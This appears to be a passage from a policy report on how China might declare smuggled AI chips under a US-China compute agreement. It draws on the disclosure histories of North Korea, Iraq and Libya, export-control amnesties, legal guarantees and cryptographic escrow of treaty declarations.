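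The 1994 Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production but postponed settling how much plutonium it had already made. The United States could treat smuggled chips the same way if it cared more about stopping future training runs than about past purchases. But the dispute over North Korea's 1992 declaration was still unresolved in 2008.

### Iraq's successive declarations

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to disclose its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors destroy them. A UN commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections until 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002 under Blix.

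In its first declarations, in 1991, Iraq admitted to having chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. It also secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with the records. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, Iraq admitted in the mid-1990s that it had practised concealment and deception. By then, the inspectors no longer set out to confirm its declarations but investigated them like evidence in a crime. Iraq submitted several more declarations that it called full and final, but it had destroyed much of what could have proved them true.

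Purchasing records were the inspectors' best tool. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches involved in Iraq's programmes. After other governments introduced export controls in the 1980s, Iraq bought through brokers in third countries, used certificates that named a false final user, and had the goods shipped through several ports. The inspectors traced these purchases through bank accounts, markings on crates, and interviews with people as junior as truck drivers.

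One supplier gave inspectors the quantity and serial numbers of the missiles it had sold to Iraq, information that UNMOVIC calls critical for establishing what had happened to them. Inspectors also found the original packaging of a nutrient used to grow bacteria and traced the company that had sold it. The company's sales figures helped them press Iraq into admitting parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

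Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked to the inspectors but not what they had said. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq so often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. A Chinese official deciding which chips to leave out of a register would be just as unsure what the broker in the Super Micro case had told US prosecutors. Beijing might declare more chips than it needed to because it could not tell which omissions Washington would notice.

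### The 12,000 pages of December 2002

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and demanded a new declaration. Iraq delivered it on 7 December, in Arabic, English and Russian, with an inventory of suppliers. About 34 pages of the chemical weapons section listed suppliers, according to BBC News' *Iraq dossier* (2002).

All fifteen members of the Security Council were entitled to read Iraq's declaration, but the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) received the full text first. Iraq complained that the United States had forced the Council's president to hand over the original copy, according to RFE/RL (2002). The ten elected members later received a version from which the inspectors had removed instructions for making weapons and the names of foreign companies. Some insisted on seeing the full text.

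The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* reported several reasons for withholding suppliers' names. Suppliers had given inspectors information in confidence, and Blix said they would stop if he published their names. A company might also have sold equipment without knowing how it would be used. The UN's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, gave the example of a firm that sold a fermenter to a brewery and later found that Iraq had used it to grow germs. Council members also worried that Iraq might have named famous companies, or firms connected with officials, to embarrass their governments.

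Rolf Ekéus, who led the inspections for most of the 1990s, had already adopted the same policy. UNMOVIC says that governments shared their most sensitive information only after they were satisfied that the inspectors could keep it secret. Even so, some governments were unwilling to disclose what their countries had supplied, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005).

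Within ten days of the handover, the Berlin newspaper *die tageszeitung* said it had obtained part of the secret list, and that 80 of the companies, more than half, were German. The *Guardian* reported this in an article that CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions on Iraq, copied to its mailing list.

The policy also did not protect suppliers from the most powerful governments. The US government had every name, and nothing in the arrangement stopped it from opening an investigation. National courts also acted independently. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced Frans van Anraat, a trader who had sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas, to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. In a chip agreement, a rule against publishing suppliers' names would likewise spare them embarrassment but not prosecution, because the US government would read the register itself.

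### Why Iraq was not believed

The main claim in Iraq's declaration, that it no longer had chemical or biological weapons, turned out to be essentially true. American and British search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. But nobody could tell this from the declaration. On 19 December 2002 Blix told the Council that his inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove it, as *U.N. Unable to Confirm or Disprove Iraq's Weapons Declaration* (2002) reports. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said it left scores of old questions unanswered, according to DVIDS's *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements*. China's foreign minister argued that the inspectors should be the ones to judge it, the Arms Control Association notes.

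Intelligence agencies compared Iraq's declaration with what they already believed. *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, checked it against British intelligence databases, Iraq's earlier declarations and the British government's published dossier on Iraqi weapons. The dossier was wrong about the stockpiles, so a truthful declaration would have failed the check against it.

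China could have the same problem with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Suppose smugglers had brought in only 290,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and China declared all of them. A US official who believed the median estimate of 660,000 would think China was hiding more than half. China would then have to prove that the other 370,000 did not exist, which would be especially hard if an earlier declaration had been false.

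Iraq admitted some breaches. UNMOVIC found that it later declared most of the chemicals and equipment it had bought outside the UN's import system while inspectors were away. It also declared test flights in which its Al Samoud missile had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. In February 2003 the inspectors ruled that the Al Samoud 2 was prohibited. Iraq began to destroy its stock under their supervision, but the United States and its allies invaded in March.

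Nobody had promised Iraq immunity. The Security Council had offered to lift its ban on Iraqi exports once disarmament was complete, but in 1997 the US Secretary of State said that Washington would not agree to this for disarmament alone. Iraq therefore had some grounds for doubting that a complete declaration would bring relief. Its officials often complained that the inspectors would keep asking for more so that sanctions could continue indefinitely. The sanctions lasted until the invasion, after which US forces detained several of the scientists and officials who had dealt with the inspectors.

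### Libya's negotiated disclosure

Libya approached the powers that could punish it before it declared anything. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan officials contacted British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. Secret talks with Britain and the United States lasted nine months. The talks became more urgent in October, after authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that can fuel a bomb. American and British experts then visited Libyan sites, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

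Libya's admission revealed that it had ordered about 10,000 centrifuges from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. It had received only a small part of the order, along with uranium gas and drawings for a nuclear warhead. Libya handed these over and told investigators about its suppliers. Much of the equipment was soon shipped to the United States.

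The IAEA's board found in March 2004 that Libya had violated its inspection agreement, as North Korea had. This time it praised the government for its cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and no sanctions followed.

The legal consequences fell mainly on the suppliers:

- **Pakistan:** Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest for five years, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.
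- **Malaysia:** Police detained Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who had arranged for a local factory to make centrifuge parts, and held him for four years without trial.
- **Germany:** A court convicted the engineer Gotthard Lerch in 2008.
- **South Africa:** Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman living there, pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence.
- **Switzerland:** Friedrich Tinner and his two sons accepted a plea deal in 2012. They had also worked with the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in their case.

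In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies linked to the network.

How much each supplier suffered depended mostly on where he lived and how useful he had been. Pakistan protected Khan, a national hero, even though he had run the whole operation. Chip resellers in Malaysia or Singapore could expect less protection, because Washington can reach them more easily.

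Libya's protection was political and largely informal. When President George W. Bush announced the deal, he said the United States would return Libya's good faith. Washington lifted most of its trade sanctions in April 2004, ended the rest of its general embargo that September, and in 2006 restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The weapons deal explains only part of this gain, because Libya had also accepted responsibility for the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and agreed to compensate the victims' families, which had already led the UN to lift its sanctions in September 2003.

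In 2007, UNMOVIC contrasted Iraq with Libya and South Africa, which had invited inspectors to check programmes they had admitted to. It noted that inspectors in both countries worked without incident and accepted the declarations. But Libya's declaration, which brought it the benefits of honest disclosure for seven years, was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities found and declared chemical weapons that his government had kept back, including artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

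Gaddafi's fall changed how other governments viewed the bargain. In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing his forces to protect civilians during the uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. The deal had never promised Gaddafi military protection, and most of his centrifuges were still in parts, so he was far from having a bomb that might have deterred NATO. But other leaders could see that American aircraft were attacking a state that, as far as anyone then knew, had kept its side of a deal made with Washington less than eight years earlier.

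### How the outcomes compare

| | North Korea, 1992 | Iraq, 1991–2002 | Libya, 2003–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the declaration exposed | A plutonium plant and contradictions about its use | Part of its weapons programmes and many foreign suppliers | An unfinished nuclear programme and Khan's network |
| Who was punished | The state, lightly | The state, through sanctions and war; a few suppliers | Mainly suppliers |
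| Protection promised | Confidentiality, under its IAEA agreement | None for Iraq; inspectors withheld suppliers' names | Better relations with London and Washington |
| Whether the state gained | Yes, from the freeze of 1994 | No | Yes, until 2011 |

Libya did best partly because it settled terms with the United States and Britain before declaring its programmes to inspectors. North Korea and Iraq made their declarations without such a deal, and both then argued with Washington about whether they had told the truth. Likewise, if US officials had already agreed what would happen to Chinese companies with smuggled chips, they would have less reason to treat China's declaration as a list of suspects.

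A similar bargain over chips would probably leave resellers to face prosecution. Beijing might accept that, since most of them are outside mainland China and some have also broken Chinese customs law. Chinese companies would be less comfortable, because their suppliers could give evidence against them in return for lighter sentences. Any supplier that expected such a deal would have good reason to destroy its records before the register was due.

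### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

North Korea and Libya had violated the NPT, and Iraq had violated binding Security Council resolutions. China, however, has accepted no duty to obey US export controls. A Chinese company that bought H100s through a reseller may have broken American law, but its purchase did not put China in breach of any treaty.

This makes an honest declaration easier for Beijing to defend. It could list the H100s and maintain that the United States had no right to restrict them, an argument Iraq could not make about its anthrax. China would breach the new agreement only by omitting chips, whereas a complete report from North Korea could have revealed a violation.

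The Security Council could lift the sanctions it had placed on Iraq, and the IAEA's board could choose to praise Libya. But no international body, including the agency in MIRI's draft treaty, could forgive chip purchases that violated US export law. China would need the US government, its rival in the agreement, to promise to forgive them.

In all three countries, the state ran the programme and bore most of the consequences at home, so the Libyan government could trade its centrifuges for an end to sanctions that hurt the whole country. In China, the risk of declaring chips would fall largely on private companies, which would gain little from the agreement.

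Chips could also keep their value after being declared. Libya gave up equipment that it had not managed to use, and Iraq's prohibited missiles were of no value to it once inspectors had found them. An H100 in a declared data centre could keep earning money if the agreement allowed its owner to run it. That should make a company more willing to declare its chips, but it also makes the threat of losing them more serious.

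Finally, China is much harder to coerce. It has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, so its leaders have little reason to fear Gaddafi's fate or Saddam Hussein's. They would have more reason to worry about how long an American promise lasts. George W. Bush made the deal with Libya, but Barack Obama was president when the bombing began. A company that declared its chips in 2027 could still be running them under a president who had never agreed to overlook how it got them.

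## Ways to make an honest declaration less costly

Before Libya declared its weapons programmes, it agreed terms with the governments it feared. China could also seek terms before declaring its chips. Washington could forgive past purchases, promise to use the register only to check the agreement, accept a less detailed declaration, or offer something in return.

### Amnesty for past purchases

An amnesty is a promise not to punish past breaches that the people responsible declare by a set date. A chip amnesty would also need an earlier cutoff date for when the chips reached their owner. If the two countries signed on 1 June 2027, the amnesty could cover chips that arrived before 1 January 2027 and that their owners declared by the end of September. Because the January cutoff would already have passed, nobody could rush to buy smuggled chips and have them forgiven. The company with 1,000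 H100s from 2024 would qualify.

US law already offers something weaker. Under *Voluntary self-disclosure*, a section of BIS's regulations, a company that reports its own violation can expect a lighter penalty. BIS decides how much lighter and can still refer the case to prosecutors, and the company gains no rights it could enforce in court. The company must also report before any US agency has learned much the same information from another source and opened an inquiry, so its report might come too late if the US government received the register first.

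The company would therefore have to confess to BIS before Beijing filed its declaration. It would then have 180 days to name everyone involved, including the reseller. Chinese officials might treat that as helping to enforce US restrictions.

Another part of the rule, more useful to the company, lets anyone tell BIS about a violation and ask permission to keep using the goods. Until September 2024, only companies that had reported their own violations could ask, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). If BIS agrees, later use no longer breaks General Prohibition Ten, although the company stays liable for what it did before. BIS could extend this permission to every chip on a register.

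Since March 2026 the Justice Department has generally declined to prosecute companies that report export violations, cooperate and correct the problem, according to Steptoe's *DOJ confirms new corporate enforcement policy applies to export control and sanctions* (2026). Exceptions cover aggravating circumstances such as serious misconduct or significant harm, and prosecutors could easily argue that 1,000 H100s in China count as an aggravating circumstance. The policy replaced a stricter one from March 2024, so the terms changed within two years.

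Leniency alone seems to have had little effect at BIS. In 2022 it introduced a fast track for minor violations, but the number of reports did not change materially over the following months, according to WTTL's *Axelrod clarifies self disclosure policy*. In 2023 it announced that deliberately not reporting a significant violation would count against a company. BIS (2024) said that reports of significant violations rose by nearly 30 per cent in the twelve months after it announced its new policies. It had changed several policies at once, so the 2023 warning may explain only part of the increase.

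### What the offshore tax amnesty showed

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, ran a much larger amnesty for Americans who had hidden money abroad. It opened the first programme in March 2009. According to an IRS fact sheet, participants settled their civil penalties and got a chance to avoid criminal prosecution. By early 2018 more than 56,000 people had taken part and paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties (IRS, 2018), or about $200,000 each.

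People came forward largely because hiding had become riskier. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay $780 million and hand over details of thousands of accounts, according to MPR News' *Tax cheats pony up $5.5 billion in amnesty program* (2013). NBER's *Efforts to Curb Tax Avoidance Offshore Paid Off, to a Degree* reports that Washington threatened tax havens with sanctions until they agreed to share account information. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017. The IRS closed the programme in 2018, partly because banks and other third parties were by then reporting far more to the agency.

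*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most did so outside the amnesty programmes and never admitted that they had broken the rules before. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, urged the IRS to find more of the "quiet disclosures" that people made to avoid the programmes' penalties.

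An American could quietly start reporting a Swiss account without explaining its past, but a chip owner could not do the same, because writing "Nvidia H100" on a Chinese form is enough to show that the chip needed a licence. Detection also differs, because Nvidia often does not know who ends up with its chips, whereas UBS knew its customers' names. The closest equivalent to UBS is a broker who testifies, like the one in the Super Micro case, and each broker may know only one part of the chain.

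An amnesty could still change the company's choice. In the earlier model, the harm from an admission was 20, and with a 10 per cent chance of discovery the company would declare only if that harm were below about 5. An amnesty that cut it to 4 would make declaring the better choice without extra inspections. Beijing would have to offer its own amnesty as well, or the company would still fear Chinese penalties.

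Critics could object that an amnesty rewards smuggling and invites more of it. Companies that obeyed the rules and made do with slower chips would have good reason to complain. It is also hard to offer an amnesty only once. After its 2009 programme, the IRS opened new ones in 2011, 2012 and 2014. It discouraged people from waiting by raising the main penalty from 20 per cent of the highest account balance in 2009 to 25 per cent in 2011 and 27.5 per cent in 2012.

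Washington could charge for chips in the same way. At 25 per cent, the share it takes from H200 sales, the company would owe about $8 million on H100s that cost $31 million. This would remove only part of the benefit of smuggling, but a strict cut-off date would deny that benefit to anyone who smuggled chips later. Sales records would show which chips left the factory after that date. To identify older chips that were still outside China at the cut-off, officials would need proof of what Chinese companies held on that date.

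Deciding whom the amnesty should exclude is harder. Washington would be least willing to forgive military laboratories and professional smugglers. But if the amnesty left out universities with defence ties, such as those C4ADS found buying restricted chips, Beijing would have to either expose them or omit them from the register.

### Promises about how officials use the information

Under a use limitation, Washington would promise to use declared information only to check the agreement. China already belongs to a treaty with such a rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its members must keep information they receive in confidence secret and may handle it only in connection with their rights and duties under the convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, may request only the data it needs. States mark their own data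 as confidential, and the OPCW assigns that data one of three grades of protection. A commission hears disputes about leaks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to declare and destroy old stocks but set no penalty for having had them. China declared former production plants. India declared more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents in 1997, five years after pledging never to acquire such weapons. South Korea declared a stockpile and asked the OPCW not to name it, so OPCW reports referred only to "a State Party".

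The IAEA's standard agreement for nuclear inspections promises the same confidentiality that North Korea received. It also lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may read it. Chinese officials could likewise keep the serial numbers in Beijing and let inspectors compare them there with a list of missing chips.

These rules have rarely had to protect evidence of offences under another member's domestic law. American law tends to favour sharing such evidence. The 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention shields companies' confidential data from public records requests, but lets officials pass the data to other federal agencies to enforce any law.

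A promise to keep the register out of court would also be too weak, because investigators could use the register to find the reseller and then prove their case from the reseller's invoices. US law gives stronger protection to witnesses whom the government compels to testify. Prosecutors may not use the testimony or anything they found because of it, and must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

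Congress granted this kind of immunity to Oliver North, a former White House aide, so that he would testify in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. Under the same rule, a prosecutor would have to show that the reseller's name came from a cooperating broker or Nvidia's records, not from the Chinese register.

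The rule could weaken cases already under way, because any reseller on trial could claim that investigators had relied on the register. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by filing their existing evidence under seal before the register arrived, as North's prosecutors did before he testified.

### Whether a president could bind the United States

A president can order prosecutors and BIS to leave declared chips alone, but the next president can reverse the order, possibly while the company is still running its H100s.

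A BIS licence for continued use would be the quickest instrument and the easiest to undo, because BIS can revoke licences and its policy changes quickly. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a broad set of controls on AI chips, in January 2025 and rescinded it by May. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial".

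A presidential pardon lasts longer, because a later president cannot withdraw it. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a class, for offences between August 1964 and March 1973. A president could similarly pardon everyone who helped to supply a declared chip before the cut-off date. But a pardon cannot cover future offences, so a company that kept running its chips might break General Prohibition Ten the next day. A pardon also would not keep the company off the Entity List, because BIS can list companies that have committed no crime.

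Even a treaty ratified with the consent of two thirds of the Senate may give a Chinese company little protection in an American court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind US courts only after Congress passes a law to carry them out. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties. In 2019, for example, Donald Trump withdrew from the treaty that banned medium-range missiles.

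Congress can override treaties too, and did so with China in 1888. Under laws that carried out a treaty between the two countries, US officials had issued certificates entitling Chinese labourers to return after a trip home. Congress cancelled the certificates while some holders were already sailing back, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1889.

A statute would be the most durable protection, because a later president could not repeal it alone. It could ban direct and indirect use of the register, let companies keep using declared chips and stop BIS from listing a company because of its entry there. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from the usual rules on court review, so the statute would also have to let companies sue.

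Congress could still repeal the statute. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census answers, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. But repeal takes a vote of both houses, which China would see coming. The strongest combination would be a treaty that takes effect only after Congress passes the statute, together with a pardon for past crimes.

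Congress may not want to legalise smuggled chips. The Democrats won both chambers in November, which leaves Trump less room to deliver on promises to Xi, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Feith supports the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive chip licences. Legislators who want to supervise individual licences are unlikely to legalise several hundred thousand smuggled chips at once.

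### Totals in bands and a neutral keeper

China could also reveal less in its declaration. In 1997 nine countries, including China, agreed to publish their stocks of civil plutonium every year, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms unless they held very little. Nobody verifies the figures, and China stopped publishing its own after reporting its stock at the end of 2016.

Declaring the chip total as a range would protect companies and their suppliers almost completely. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so Beijing might declare 1.5 to 2.5 million. But if the true figure were 1.6 million, China could add another 900,000 without making its declaration false. That is enough for 900 clusters of 1,000 H100s, each of which could break the limit in the MIRI treaty within twelve days. Ranges might be enough for a first exchange of figures, but not for a strict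 cap.

A neutral body could hold the full register and tell Washington only whether the numbers added up. Beijing would need to trust the body's staff, and the UN weapons inspections in Iraq are a discouraging example. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used monitoring equipment belonging to UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

A computer could do part of the checking instead. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends building a data centre that both sides have checked and that can process each side's secret data without revealing it to the other. The United States could enter the serial numbers of chips it cannot find, and China could enter its register. The machine would report only how many of the missing chips were not in the register. It would have to refuse short lists, because a US official who entered a single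 serial number would learn whether that chip was in China's register. The Oxford researchers think such a system is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

### How a cryptographic escrow works

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a way for a state to commit to a complete declaration before revealing any of it (*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*). They had North Korea in mind, because it feared that the United States would use a list of its nuclear sites as a list of targets. Glaser and Philippe had earlier applied the idea to warhead stocks in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

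The method relies on hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of fixed length. If one digit of the text changes, the string changes completely. In practice nobody can work back from the string to the text, or find two texts that give the same string. For Chinese chips, the escrow could work like this:

1. Beijing lays a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. North Korea needs 151,200 points. A rectangle around China needs about 8 million.
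2. Officials write an entry for every point, giving the chips there or stating that there are none. They add a secret random number and a second random number supplied by Washington, and then hash the entry.
3. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then do the same with the results. After 24 rounds a single string remains, called the root.
4. Beijing publishes the root, which commits it to all 8 million entries.
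5. To open one site, Beijing reveals that entry and the 24 neighbouring hashes on the way to the root. US officials repeat the calculation. If they get the published root, the entry was in the original declaration. Inspectors then visit the site, and the other entries stay secret.

Without the secret number, US officials could guess an entry by hashing "1,000 H100s" with every address in China until they found a match. Washington's own number proves that Beijing wrote the entry after receiving that number. Empty points have hashes too, so the root does not reveal how many sites there are.

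An entry can also have layers. The first could give the address and total computing power, the second the chip types and the third the serial numbers. Beijing could open the first layer at once and wait to open the third until Congress had passed a use limitation. Inspectors would have to agree not to read the serial numbers on site in the meantime.

An escrow would also help with the amnesty. A chip smuggled into China after Beijing published the root would not be on the sealed list, so its owner could not credibly claim to have held it earlier.

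### What escrow cannot catch

Inspectors can test whether entries are true by asking Beijing to open them. If a tenth of the entries were false and inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But Beijing might insist on choosing the order, as Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea would prefer, and leave the false entries until last. It could also refuse to open them, as North Korea refused to open its two suspected waste sites.

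Random checks do not reveal sites that Beijing has left out of its declaration. If Washington suspected one, it could name the place, and Beijing would have to prove whether the sealed declaration included it. Inspectors would go to an undeclared site at once, but would visit a declared one only when its turn came. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives a state good reason to declare everything from the start.

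The threat is weaker for chips, because intelligence agencies may never notice a building with 1,000 H100s. Beijing would also learn from each question what US intelligence knows, and a truthful answer would confirm a Chinese site.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea with proofs that a state has kept within a treaty's limits, without revealing its data. China could use such a proof to show that its sealed entries add up to less than a cap, but not that they match what is in the data centres. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could demonstrate restraint without a treaty partner by letting satellites check that randomly chosen missile silos are empty. This would not work for a chip register, because satellites cannot see which chips a building contains.

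| Declaration | What stays hidden | Cheating it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total in a band | Holders, suppliers, chip types and Huawei's yields | Extra chips up to the top of the band, or a false total |
| Full register with a neutral keeper | Everything but the keeper's findings, unless staff leak it | Sites that neither the keeper nor its informants know about |
| Escrow opened site by site | All unopened entries | Omitted sites, and false entries that Beijing opens last or never |
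| Proof that the total is under a cap | Everything else | False entries and omitted sites |

No arms-control treaty has used an escrow, although Bitcoin and the public logs of website certificates use the same kind of hash tree. The escrow also only delays exposure. When Beijing opens the company's entry in full, Washington will see 1,000 H100s, and by then the company will need a US statute to protect it.

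### Trading chips or controls for a declaration

Washington could offer chips in exchange for a declaration. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already works a little like this, since Chinese buyers get better chips if they accept conditions such as disclosing their remote users. The result is not encouraging, as few of the chips have reached the mainland, largely because Beijing has restricted imports.

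*Verification for International AI Governance* classifies chip sharing as an agreement that states could verify today, provided the sender is willing to accept the risk that the receiver will misuse the chips, because the sender cannot fully control what happens to them later.

The parties could limit that risk by trading in stages. Suppose Beijing opened ten sites at a time and Washington licensed 50,000 H200s after each successful round of inspections. If Beijing stopped after three rounds, it would have 150,000 chips and Washington would have inspected 30 sites. Washington should base the number of licenses on the sites inspected, not on the number of smuggled chips declared, because otherwise the companies that had smuggled the most would gain the most.

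Some people would let China have far more than H200s. MIRI's researchers believe superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. If so, a US lead offers little protection, and knowing where China's chips are matters more than keeping chips from China. Their draft agreement would make chip sales between the parties easier once both were under inspection.

Chatham House argues that smuggling has weakened the controls and that developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. A government that expects its controls to lose value may have another reason to trade them away early. But if Chatham House is right, Beijing can also wait for the controls to weaken without offering anything in return. Chatham House does not propose a trade and would rather combine several restrictions, including checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, and coordinate them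 with allies.

Feith draws the opposite conclusion from China's shortage of chips. He told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He rejects the argument that selling chips to China would slow its efforts to make its own, and says relaxing the controls "would subsidize" those efforts. His testimony does not discuss a compute agreement, but someone who shares his view would see little reason to give up a large and growing lead in return for a declaration that China might falsify.

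The disagreement is partly about how long the lead will last. Feith's figures concern hardware, where the gap is wide, while Chatham House's argument concerns what developers can achieve with the hardware they have. The controls would be worth less than Feith thinks if efficient software let China keep up, but a great deal if the best models kept needing more and more chips.

The two governments also value the same controls very differently. Washington could allow H200 sales without giving up much, but Beijing has shown little interest in those chips. Beijing has asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which supporters of controls most want to withhold because Huawei depends on it.

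Beijing may also expect concessions without having to disclose anything, which would leave it no reason to offer a chip register in exchange. Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies after China threatened to restrict rare earths. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump has suggested that Washington might let Chinese companies buy Blackwells in two or three years, once better chips have overtaken them.

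A freeze on new chip controls might be easier to trade. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington could promise a freeze for as long as Beijing kept opening sites. It would keep its existing controls, and Beijing would have less reason to fear that its declaration would lead to the next restriction.

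### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials condemn the controls without offering more transparency in exchange for their removal. The foreign ministry called the November rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain.

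Scholars in China doubt that Washington will change course. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not alter the "fundamental choices" the United States had made to compete with China. HeadTopics reports that Jyh-An Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, said the United States was looking for more bargaining chips and that semiconductors might be its most valuable remaining advantage. If Beijing shares their view, it will expect Washington to use a declaration to gain an advantage.

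China has also been reluctant to disclose details of its nuclear arsenal. Its officials have long said that openness about intentions matters more than publishing numbers, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in 2013 that China's nuclear deterrent rests on an attacker's uncertainty about whether it could destroy every Chinese warhead. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington to protest US weapons sales to Taiwan.

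Chan, the Brookings researcher, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump is more willing to hold discussions because he is confident in the American lead. That lead would make it easier for Washington to publish its own total first, which would answer one Chinese objection.
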